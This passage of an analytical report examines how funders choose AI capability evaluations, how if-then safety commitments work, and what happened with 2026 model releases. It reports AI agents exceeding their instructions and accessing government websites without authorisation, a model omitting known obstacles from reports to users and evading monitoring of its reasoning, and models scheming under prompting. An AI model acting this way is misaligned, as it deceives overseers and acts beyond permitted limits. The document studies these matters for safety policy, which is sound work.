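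Tractability scores also go out of date quickly, because they depend on what other people are funding. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the American government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of leading models before release. The survey respondents could not have taken this order into account, and a foundation considering cyber evaluations now has to ask what its money would add to the government's programme.

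Some grantmakers ask about neglectedness separately. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team writes notes on a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a placement description from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The survey's phrase "additional investment" partly captures neglectedness, but only if raters know who else is working on the problem.

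### Agreeing on the order but not the size

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, valued the same 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed the researchers two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The method set no limit on these ratios, whereas multiplying two 1-to-5 ratings can make one area look at most 25 times as good as another.

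The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one document was than another. Fin Moorhouse judged the best document to be roughly 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he estimated 33 times.

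In a comment under Sempere's post, Leech explained how such large ratios can arise. A short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern an issue 1,000 times less important and contain 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these guesses makes the book 100 billion times as valuable, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. Another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition for the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because the impact depends so much on a few specific events, such as one funder making a better decision.

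Each participant spent only an hour or two on the task, and none of them was choosing evaluation projects. But they agreed on order and disagreed on size, which suggests that the 2025 survey's rankings may be more reliable than the gaps between its scores. Even if a panel puts two areas in the right order, scores of 20 and 16 don't justify giving the first area a quarter more money.

Sempere's second experiment was closer to a real funding decision. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated how much good a set of past grants had done. Most of them used two methods: the app, and a tree of estimates that compared each grant with a reference grant. They gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of. The two ranges that one person gave for the same grant often did not overlap.

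After an hour's discussion, the participants' estimates mostly overlapped. Sempere called this a weak sign of accuracy, since people may converge because of social pressure as well as shared facts. Wide ranges also make overlap more likely, and one participant's range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The exercise took about three to five person-hours per grant, which is little time for grants of at least $100,000. A funder could repeat it but also keep the estimates from before the discussion, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

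For more important decisions, Sempere recommended writing out the steps by which a project would have its effect. He tried this on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that was part of Oxford University when it received its 2018 grant. He guessed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then come from Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the British company to build it. He also guessed that the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He calculated that the group had reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. The correct result from his inputs is 0.162, twice as high, but he multiplied by the starting chance of 50% as well as by the gain of 5 points. Readers can find and correct this mistake because he showed the steps, which they couldn't do if he had given only a score of 4 out of 5.

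### Selecting by criteria

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for better capability evaluations set requirements for new benchmarks:

1. Relevance to global catastrophe. The tasks must measure an ability that matters in a plausible threat model. A test of cyber-offence is better than a test of general coding, and a test of the hardest steps in an attack is better still.
2. Agents. The model must break a problem into parts and work through them without a person guiding it.
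3. Construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the real-world ability it claims to measure. A model that scores well should do well at the real work, and a model that scores badly should do badly.
4. Difficulty. The test must resist saturation, the point at which models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Success on it should be clear evidence of serious risk.
5. Good scientific practice. The team must document the tools and prompts it gave the model, keep some representative questions private, and check whether models do better on the public ones.

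A proposal has to meet all five requirements. Strength on one can't make up for failing another, whereas the survey's formula lets high importance make up for low tractability. The stricter rule suits requirements such as construct validity, because a benchmark that measures the wrong thing is of little use, however hard or well documented it is.

Some of the requirements conflict. Tasks that take experts days are expensive, so a difficult benchmark will probably have few of them. If a model passes 10 tasks out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. A team might have to use easier tasks to get a precise result.

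Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worries that people often build evaluations mainly because they want to do something about AI risk. He often sees ideas that fail all four of his criteria. First, researchers should be able to measure the capability rigorously, with a test simple enough that onlookers can tell its designers didn't arrange the result. Second, the test should register large improvements at many levels of ability, so that it's useful for more than the moment when models cross one threshold. Third, it should cover something clearly worrying, such as hacking or deception. Fourth, it should lead to a useful response. If nobody knows what that response would be, he thinks working it out is often more valuable than building the test.

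Ngo supports funding talented people to work on evaluations. He wants his criteria to influence how they do the research more than who gets a grant.

Ngo and Open Philanthropy disagree about automated AI R&D. It comes first on Open Philanthropy's list of capabilities to test, because a model that could do this work might speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to respond. This ability would also be an early sign of ability in other sciences. Ngo objects that only people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe worry about automated R&D, and that even they don't consider it necessary for one. Too few people rated the area in the survey to settle the matter.

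The disagreement partly depends on who will use the result. Ngo's objection is strong if the test is meant to persuade a sceptical legislator. It is much weaker if the test is for a developer that already treats automated AI research as a danger, as several do in their threat models. Such a developer already accepts that the question matters and needs to know how close its model is to that capability.

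Unlike Ngo's last criterion, none of Open Philanthropy's five covers who would act on a result. The call does invite research on when high scores justify action, but a team could meet every requirement for a new benchmark without naming a decision it would inform. Such a test may be worth nothing, as the last section showed.

### What funders asked for in 2026

The call for capability evaluations from Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, keeps the same criteria but no longer accepts expressions of interest. The funder's call for work on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving says it expects to give more to the field in 2026 but will put more staff time into looking for critical gaps itself. The chance that a team with a good idea gets funded therefore depends more on whether a grantmaker has already noticed the gap it would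 fill.

Biology was not among the four areas of special interest in 2025, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a separate call for work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, with short expressions of interest due by 11 May. One reason it gave was that AI could make novel weapons easier to develop. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists safeguards for AI and biotechnology alongside clean air and protective equipment. A pathogen test would therefore have to compete with masks and air filters for funding, and its supporters would have to explain how its results would help protect people.

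Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, asked for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* sets a deadline of 17 May and lists two grant sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. Those terms allow slow research on evaluation methods.

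Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five AI grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to evaluate how models manipulate people. Founders Pledge chose this subject partly because Google was the only major developer whose safety policy formally tracked manipulation. The evaluations also had a user, the EU AI Office, which lacked the capacity to run them itself, and a deadline of 2 August, when the office would gain enforcement powers.

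A third grant, of $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, which is building a public dashboard rather than a new test. The dashboard will let people compare results across models and companies. Founders Pledge reasoned that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark when nobody records the testing conditions, so researchers can't build on one another's findings. The remaining two grants paid for campaigning to protect Britain's AI safety institutions and for coordination among about 130 organisations.

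Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy funded different kinds of work. A benchmark that stays difficult for years may not be ready in time for a regulator's August deadline. A six-month sprint can meet that deadline, but it leaves little time to develop tasks that would challenge the best human specialists.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, used two further criteria. Applicants must show a clear path to impact and propose research that would not happen without the money. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists four priorities: safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems, alignment with human intentions, and resilience. Capability tests are not among them, perhaps because the institute builds those itself.

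### One proposal, judged both ways

Suppose a team asks for $500,000 to write 400 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments, which is where the novice in the pathogen example gets stuck. The team will finish in nine months, keep half of the questions private and publish margins of error. A panel scores the proposal on the survey's two statements, with $500,000 in place of $10 million. Importance averages 4.5, because everyone on the panel worries about biological weapons. Tractability averages 4.8, because nobody doubts that the team can write the questions. The product is 21.6, higher than for any area in the real survey.

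Open Philanthropy's criteria would rule out the proposal. Although the threat is relevant and the scientific practice is good, the model doesn't have to act as an agent, and an expert could answer each question in minutes. Picking an answer from a list is also very different from talking a novice through a failed experiment. The proposal would do better on some of Ngo's criteria than on others, because the quiz is simple and the subject is clearly worrying, but the proposal doesn't name anyone who would act on a score.

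The panel's high score comes mostly from an easy mistake. The reviewers judged whether the team would deliver its quiz, but the tractability statement is about whether the money would bring progress on the area's underlying problems.

Suppose the team redesigns the project to meet the criteria. In each of 20 tasks, an agent has to plan and correct a harmless procedure that takes a specialist a week, and specialists attempt the same tasks for comparison. The project will cost $3 million and take two years. The panel raises importance to 4.8 but lowers tractability to 3, because the team might not finish. The product of the two ratings is now 14.4, which would rank 32nd in the survey. The project now meets the criteria, but its score is a third lower than before the redesign.

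The criteria are probably right here, but more because of what current models can do than because of either method. Open Philanthropy had reported by early 2025 that a model matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so most people would expect a strong new model to pass the quiz, and a pass would change few minds. If models still failed such quizzes, the cheap version would be a sensible first check and the $3 million version could wait. The reviewers can check whether they do, before paying for either version, by running current models on existing biology questions.

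## Whether a test result changes what anyone does

Suppose the redesigned laboratory test gets its $3 million, and a new model passes it two years later. What happens next depends on whether anyone has promised to respond to such a result or is legally required to. Without a promise or a legal requirement, the developer can publish the score and release the model on the same day.

A promise to respond to a dangerous capability also requires a test for that capability. If a developer promises to act once its model gives a novice a substantially better chance of making a pathogen, someone has to decide which tasks would show that, and what score on them. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says companies often ask which specific tests could stand in for each threshold and who could run them. His team works on how dangerous-capability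 tests should be used, and one common answer is to trigger security requirements.

Anthropic had the opposite gap in April 2026, with a worrying result for Mythos Preview but no threshold for cyberattacks.

### How an if-then commitment works

The usual way to join a test to a response is an if-then commitment. The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published while it was still ARC Evals. A developer says in advance which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR wanted every such policy to have five parts. For the pathogen example, they would work roughly like this:

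1. Limits. The developer names the observation that would make it unsafe to carry on, such as a model that can walk a novice through biology protocols in detail.
2. Protections. It states what it would need at that point. Users must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and security must be good enough that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and strip out the refusals.
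3. Evaluation. It tests often enough to catch warning signs before a model passes the limit.
4. Response. If it can't stop users from getting help, it doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.
5. Accountability. Outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word, and the developer can't rewrite the policy in a hurry or in private.

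People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a policy like this. Painter points out that someone who thinks the danger is remote or imaginary has little reason to object, because a developer has to act only if its models reach the threshold. But the agreement depends on accurate tests, and METR warned that researchers might fail to build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

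METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue if it believed that its rivals' progress had already made the risk unacceptable, and that it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. After some readers worried that it was offering them in place of regulation, it revised the text in October 2023 to say that it was not.

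Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also first published in September 2023, ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined because nobody had yet built a model that would reach them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, other companies promised to publish thresholds with matching safeguards, and Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20 by February 2025. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and its thresholds "High" and "Critical".

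*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the best account of what such a policy changed inside a company. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 protections, which included filters to stop users from tricking a model into helping. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made them as strong without the policy, but he is less sure that they were worth the effort.

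He also describes a smaller effect. Anthropic published a report explaining why its protections met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Painter has seen similar effects elsewhere. In his experience, companies with these policies hire more people for security and safety, because managers realise that this work could one day delay their next model.

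### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy. Karnofsky writes that people understood the old one as a promise to pause development if the company's protections fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The new policy contains no such promise. It has recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular risk reports. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a report how the model's abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what the company did to encourage regulation.

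Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several reasons for it. The next safety levels seemed to call for protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for those levels within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have that protection by then without halting development, perhaps for years. He thinks a halt by one company would mostly help competitors close behind it.

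His other reason is that staff knew that declaring a model to be over the next threshold could severely damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A stricter commitment can therefore make the test behind it less reliable. In the earlier worked example, raising the developer's rate of action from 30% to 90% tripled the value of the better test. That gain disappears if the developer also starts reading borderline results leniently, cutting the detection rate from 80% to about 42%.

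METR's escape clause assumed that a developer would at some point have clear evidence of danger to show the authorities. Karnofsky now thinks that assumption was a mistake. Anthropic still could not show whether the risk was low or high more than nine months after switching on its ASL-3 protections, despite a randomised trial. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He fears that a company that stopped work there would look as though it was raising a false alarm.

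Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in the company's freedom to continue its work. However, his account of the pressure on its risk assessments is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

People still dispute how much Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that a promise to pause under a given condition is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Either way, evaluators can conclude that a voluntary threshold lasts only as long as the company is willing to carry out the response attached to it.

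### The case against evaluation

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think that the whole enterprise of outside evaluation is a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A test result reduces risk only if someone has to act on it.
2. Nobody has ever forced a developer to withhold, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluator's findings.
3. Outside testing therefore does little good, and it takes money and people away from campaigning for the laws that would give it force.
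4. It also does harm by shifting the burden of proof. When leading experts warn of extinction, developers should have to show that their work is safe. Evaluators instead let them carry on until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

The campaigners also say that evaluators stay silent about extinction because they depend on companies for access and share staff and friends with them, and that the public mistakes this silence for reassurance.

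Evaluators' own statements partly support this argument. When Apollo Research explained how its work would reduce risk, it assumed, among other things, that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The UK AI Security Institute has said that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who considers evaluations a cornerstone of good AI policy, raised a related worry in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, he argued that the conditions evaluators worked under were weakening their influence.

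One cause is the reward for alarming results. A headline saying that a model can deceive its users is almost as striking when the model does so 1% of the time as when it does so half the time, so evaluators gain little attention by measuring how often it happens. Alarming results also benefit developers, because a model that looks dangerous looks capable too.

People also interpret the findings in opposite ways. If a model schemes after a tester has prompted it to pursue a goal at any cost, worried readers see the scheming as evidence of danger, while sceptics attribute it to the prompt. That makes it hard for the two sides to agree on a threshold for scheming.

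Leicht's most serious point is that inaction becomes normal. Developers kept publishing worrying results and releasing the models anyway. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that evaluators were worried last time as well. He thinks evaluators should object loudly to release if their results show serious danger now, and stop presenting the results so dramatically if they only show where the technology is heading.

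He suggests attaching a recommendation to each set of results, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and stating whether a finding concerns the present model or the trend. The recommendation could come from a neutral body instead of the evaluators. For the pathogen test, a report might recommend that a model that completes 12 of the 20 tasks go only to vetted laboratories. Readers could then see whether the developer had followed the advice, and later whether it had been too cautious.

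### What the defenders say

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, thinks a test result can be useful even if no one has to act on it. In the LessWrong discussion, she described METR's purpose as keeping AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to be "boring and neutral", explaining instead of persuading. She gave several ways this could help. Governments may become much more willing to act, and would then need good information. Independent reviewers may find problems in a company's safeguards that its own staff missed. And if a model causes a serious incident short of catastrophe, METR can make it more likely that the public hears about it and that someone analyses it properly.

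None of this requires an if-then commitment, though Barnes acknowledged that she might have emphasized such commitments more in the past. Her account is hard to test, because information can always turn out to be useful later. Another participant in the discussion thought METR's work was probably good but said it was still unclear how its main measurements would make the world better.

Other defenders argue that ready-made tests make laws easier to pass, because legislators are reluctant to require something nobody knows how to do. If evaluators already have working methods, a law only has to make cooperation with them compulsory. METR made a similar argument in 2023, when it hoped that regulators would one day draw on the companies' experience and hire the people who had gained it.

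Karnofsky says that a requirement to have some kind of responsible scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising AI laws that legislators have passed or nearly passed. But he has seen nothing close to a law that requires specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Critics point out that some measures, such as making developers liable for harm or limiting new data centres, don't need capability tests. Karnofsky answers that he has seen almost no political support for slowing AI down immediately, and more for rules that depend on test results.

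It is harder to say whether evaluation has drawn people away from campaigning. Barnes said that METR had hired only two or three people from full-time technical safety jobs. Another participant then listed 14 METR staff, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. Both claims can be true, because METR may have taken few people from technical research while employing people who would have made good campaigners.

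Defenders reply that evaluators can't have shifted the burden of proof to the public, because it already lies there wherever no law says otherwise. They compare AI with medicines. American manufacturers could once sell almost any drug, and Congress made them prove safety and effectiveness only in stages, after disasters, building on earlier and weaker laws.

Anthropic's decision of May 2025 is a better answer. The company added protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, even though no one had shown that it was high. The burden of proof fell on the developer, which could not meet it because of the test results. So the rule attached to a test determines who has to prove what. But evaluators also influence this through the claims they make. Painter distinguishes between a company that explores what its model can do and one that finds an upper limit on the model's ability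 by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second kind of evidence can support a claim that the model is safe, and he warned in early 2025 that it was becoming harder to produce.

### Releases that changed in 2026

The events of 2026 test the critics' argument better than anything available when they first made it. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI withheld the model's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. This is the clearest case so far of an if-then commitment working as METR described, although OpenAI might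 have restricted the functions anyway.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, which competes for business customers, responded to the result by tightening its restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

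OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, deciding in late September not to release it. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about its work.

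OpenAI held the model back though nothing obliged it to, and it didn't announce that the model had crossed a capability threshold. So a test result can matter even when no one has to act on it, as long as someone who can act is willing to.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 and then releasing GPT-6.2 less than two months later, but outsiders can't check, because the company never said what score would have been good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through the test results that OpenAI published with the release. GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. How a model reports on its work had been one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

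Incidents may explain some of this caution better than tests do. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has strengthened its requirements since July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also paused training of its most capable models in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. If these incidents made the company careful, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond to a bad test result in a year without them. But OpenAI still needed tests to decide that GPT-6.1 fell short and GPT-6.2 did not.

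Anthropic's slowdown has even less to do with test results. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He told readers that no particular incident or concern lay behind the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A few weeks earlier, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Barnes would hope for METR to have that kind of influence, but the timing alone doesn't show that its report contributed to the delay. The delay does show that a company can slow down for six weeks without a written pledge to do so, though the old policy might have required a halt of years.

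The critics' broader conclusion that testing achieves little did not survive 2026, but they still seem to be right that no outside evaluator has forced a developer to change a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in its contents, but these concern the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached one of its thresholds, and it attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 to concerns among its own researchers.

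### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic made all these decisions voluntarily. They also have legal duties in Europe and California, but neither jurisdiction requires a model to reach a particular test result before release. Leicht had noted that no such requirement existed anywhere.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce the serious risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine one that refuses. Developers may also sign a code of practice that adds outside evaluation in many cases. The Act doesn't specify what test result would justify a withdrawal, so an official who wanted to order one would need a test that could survive a legal challenge from the developer.

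California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If-then commitments in these frameworks are therefore legally binding, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the responses, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

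Amodei has called for American federal law to go further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That amounts to METR's 2023 proposal with the state in charge of the response. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that only legislation can ensure that every company complies. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which removes Karnofsky's main objection to pausing and gives Anthropic a commercial interest in the law.

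The stage of development at which a law applies matters as much as the threshold. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping their strongest future models in-house. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover those models. Amodei proposes risk assessments before training and before internal use as well, and OpenAI says it already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

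### Choosing between a test and a standard

An organisation deciding where to put its staff can start by finding which part is missing. For cyberattacks in April 2026, Anthropic had test results but no threshold, so another cyber test would have added little, while a few weeks spent persuading the company to adopt a threshold could have added a lot. Similarly, OpenAI already measures whether agents stay within their instructions and has held back a model over this. An outside group could press the company to publish the score it requires, which would take far less work than building a new benchmark.

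Europe is more likely to lack a credible test than the power to act on its result. The Commission can act against a dangerous model, but it first has to establish that the model is dangerous. A group that can build a credible test of a risk the Act covers should probably do so before joining another standards committee.

When a company has a threshold and a test but interprets the results itself, outside review may be more useful than a new test or a new rule. Karnofsky's description of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that such review is needed more when the company has more to lose from a positive result. Painter wanted more outside specialists to check whether companies' results support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which they could do with existing tests.

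For the pathogen question, both leading developers already apply strong safeguards at their current biology thresholds. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities, and Anthropic has had its ASL-3 protections since 2025. Another test showing that a model can help a novice would change neither company's decision. The decisions still open are about the next threshold up, where planning the response needs as much work as designing the test. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment partly because it saw no way to meet the requirements in time. Karnofsky concludes that a commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. People working on a standard could therefore look for responses that a developer could carry out within months, such as limiting a model to vetted laboratories, and get developers to agree to them before anyone knows the test result.

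The $3 million laboratory test would take two years, so a team could reasonably start it before the matching threshold exists.

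## How hard a test should be

A test that takes two years to build has to suit models that don't exist yet. If it is too easy, every new model will pass and developers will learn nothing. If it is too hard, dangerous models may fail along with the safe ones. Open Philanthropy required difficult benchmarks, but the right difficulty depends on what a pass or fail is meant to show.

### Ruling a danger out or in

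A test can rule out a danger, if failing it shows that the model is safe in that respect, or rule one in, if passing it shows that the model is dangerous, but few tests do both. A model that can't answer undergraduate questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so an easy quiz can rule that danger out. Passing the quiz is much weaker evidence of danger, since many harmless models can also answer textbook questions.

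A laboratory trial in which novices have to produce a virus is more informative if they succeed than if they fail. If they succeed with a model's help and fail without it, the model is very probably dangerous. If they fail even with its help, the model may be harmless, or the novices may have been clumsy, bad at using AI or short of time.

This example uses invented numbers to show when each kind of test is useful. As before, the developer loses 100 by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and 20 by adding safeguards. Among dangerous models, 98% pass an easy quiz and 50% pass a laboratory trial. Among safe models, 60% pass the quiz and 1% pass the trial.

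| | Easy quiz | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a pass, if it was 10% before | 15% | 85% |
| Chance of danger after a fail, if it was 10% before | 0.6% | 5% |
| Value of the test when the chance of danger is 10% | 0 | 3.8 |
| Value of the test when the chance of danger is 50% | 3.2 | 0 |

When the chance of danger is 10%, the developer would release the model untested. If the model passes the quiz, the developer would still release it, because the expected loss from release is then 15, less than the loss of 20 from adding safeguards. If the model passes the trial, the expected loss from release rises to 85, so the developer adds safeguards. When the chance of danger is 50%, the developer would add safeguards without any test. If the model fails the trial, the chance of danger is still 34%, so the safeguards stay. If it fails the quiz, the chance falls to 5%, and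 the developer can release it without safeguards.

A hard test is therefore useful for stopping a developer that would otherwise go ahead, and an easy test for reassuring one that would otherwise hold back. The leading developers already have strong safeguards at the current biology thresholds, so only a test that rules out the danger could change a decision there. At the next threshold up, they need a test that can show that the danger is present.

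### Righetti's ladder of biology tests

Luca Righetti, who was working at METR by early 2026, argued in 2024 that the biology tests of the time could show that a model wasn't dangerous, but not that it was. He imagined the head of an AI company trying one test after another to find out whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

The company starts with knowledge questions. By 2024 models were scoring among the top 1% of entrants in the Biology Olympiad, but sceptics replied that the models were only repeating what anyone could look up. The British government's institute then had experts write questions whose answers can't be found with a search engine. Models did about as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything. Even this doesn't show that a model could help make a weapon, because laboratory work needs a detailed plan,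 called a protocol, adapted to the particular laboratory.

The next test is troubleshooting. FutureHouse, which made LAB-Bench, gave models a protocol, described what had gone wrong and asked for the cause. Models did far worse than PhD researchers, although the researchers could use tools that the models lacked. If its model fails this test, the imaginary company can release it with some confidence. But if a later model passes, the company still won't know whether a layperson would think to ask it the right questions, or could measure out a few millionths of a litre without contaminating the sample.

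The company could therefore run an uplift study, in which novices attempt a few relevant laboratory tasks with or without the model. But even if the model clearly helped, critics could say that completing a few tasks is far short of building a weapon.

At each stage, failing the test suggests that the model is safe, but if the model passes, the company only builds a slightly harder test. Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models could match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures such as locking down the weights or pausing development. This had largely happened by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a later post for METR (2026), Righetti concludes that companies can no longer rely on benchmarks alone to assess the risk.

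He proposed that evaluators first ask what evidence would convince people that a company must take very costly action, then design a test that could provide it, and only then make compromises. His own proposed test is a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and the other half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage, about three months and the promise of a large reward. They would have to find and adapt the protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the manual skills by themselves.

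People would also need to agree in advance on what counts as a pass. Righetti asked whether it would be alarming enough if 5% of participants succeeded, or whether it would take 50%, but did not settle on an answer. OpenAI had earlier treated an expert's score of 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of concern, though it admitted the number was fairly arbitrary.

### Objections to the full trial

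Righetti conceded that his trial would cost more and take longer than anything companies had announced, and that it might be unethical. To reduce the danger, he suggested using a virus known to be defective, having an expert ready to step in, and having a trusted team work with law enforcement to carry out the most dangerous steps separately. Each precaution makes the trial less like the real threat, so sceptics could still raise some of the objections the trial was meant to answer.

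Both groups might also succeed. That would be alarming, but it wouldn't count against the model, because the novices could manage without it. Restricting the model would do little good, and governments would need other protections, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

The choice of participants also affects the difficulty. Many people have spent a month in a laboratory, and an attacker could recruit one of them or pay for lessons, so a trial of complete beginners might find no danger even though the model was already useful to people with a little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for groups with different expertise. State laboratories may gain little from AI because they are already capable, yet a modest gain there could matter more than a large one for a lone amateur. METR's post warns that trials with experts will be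 much harder to run, because teams of experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success in novel research.

A single very hard test also gives little warning, because a developer whose models keep failing it can't tell whether they are getting closer to passing. One of Righetti's readers proposed several levels of test instead, each corresponding to a different level of danger.

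### Where on the scale to put the tests

Bova and colleagues show how to work out what happens when testers cover some levels of danger better than others. They put danger on a single scale, y, and estimate a model's level from the highest level any test has detected. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y.

Suppose that a model has crossed a threshold, y*. Testers miss the crossing if every test between y* and the model's true level fails to find anything. The chance of that is

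exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral running from y* to the true level. The exponential comes from multiplying many small chances of a miss. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the tests covering a slice of the scale 0.01 wide have a 0.5% chance of detecting the danger and a 99.5% chance of missing it. One whole level contains 100 such slices. The chance of missing in all of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61%.

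In an invented case with the threshold at 7, the chance of detecting the crossing is as follows.

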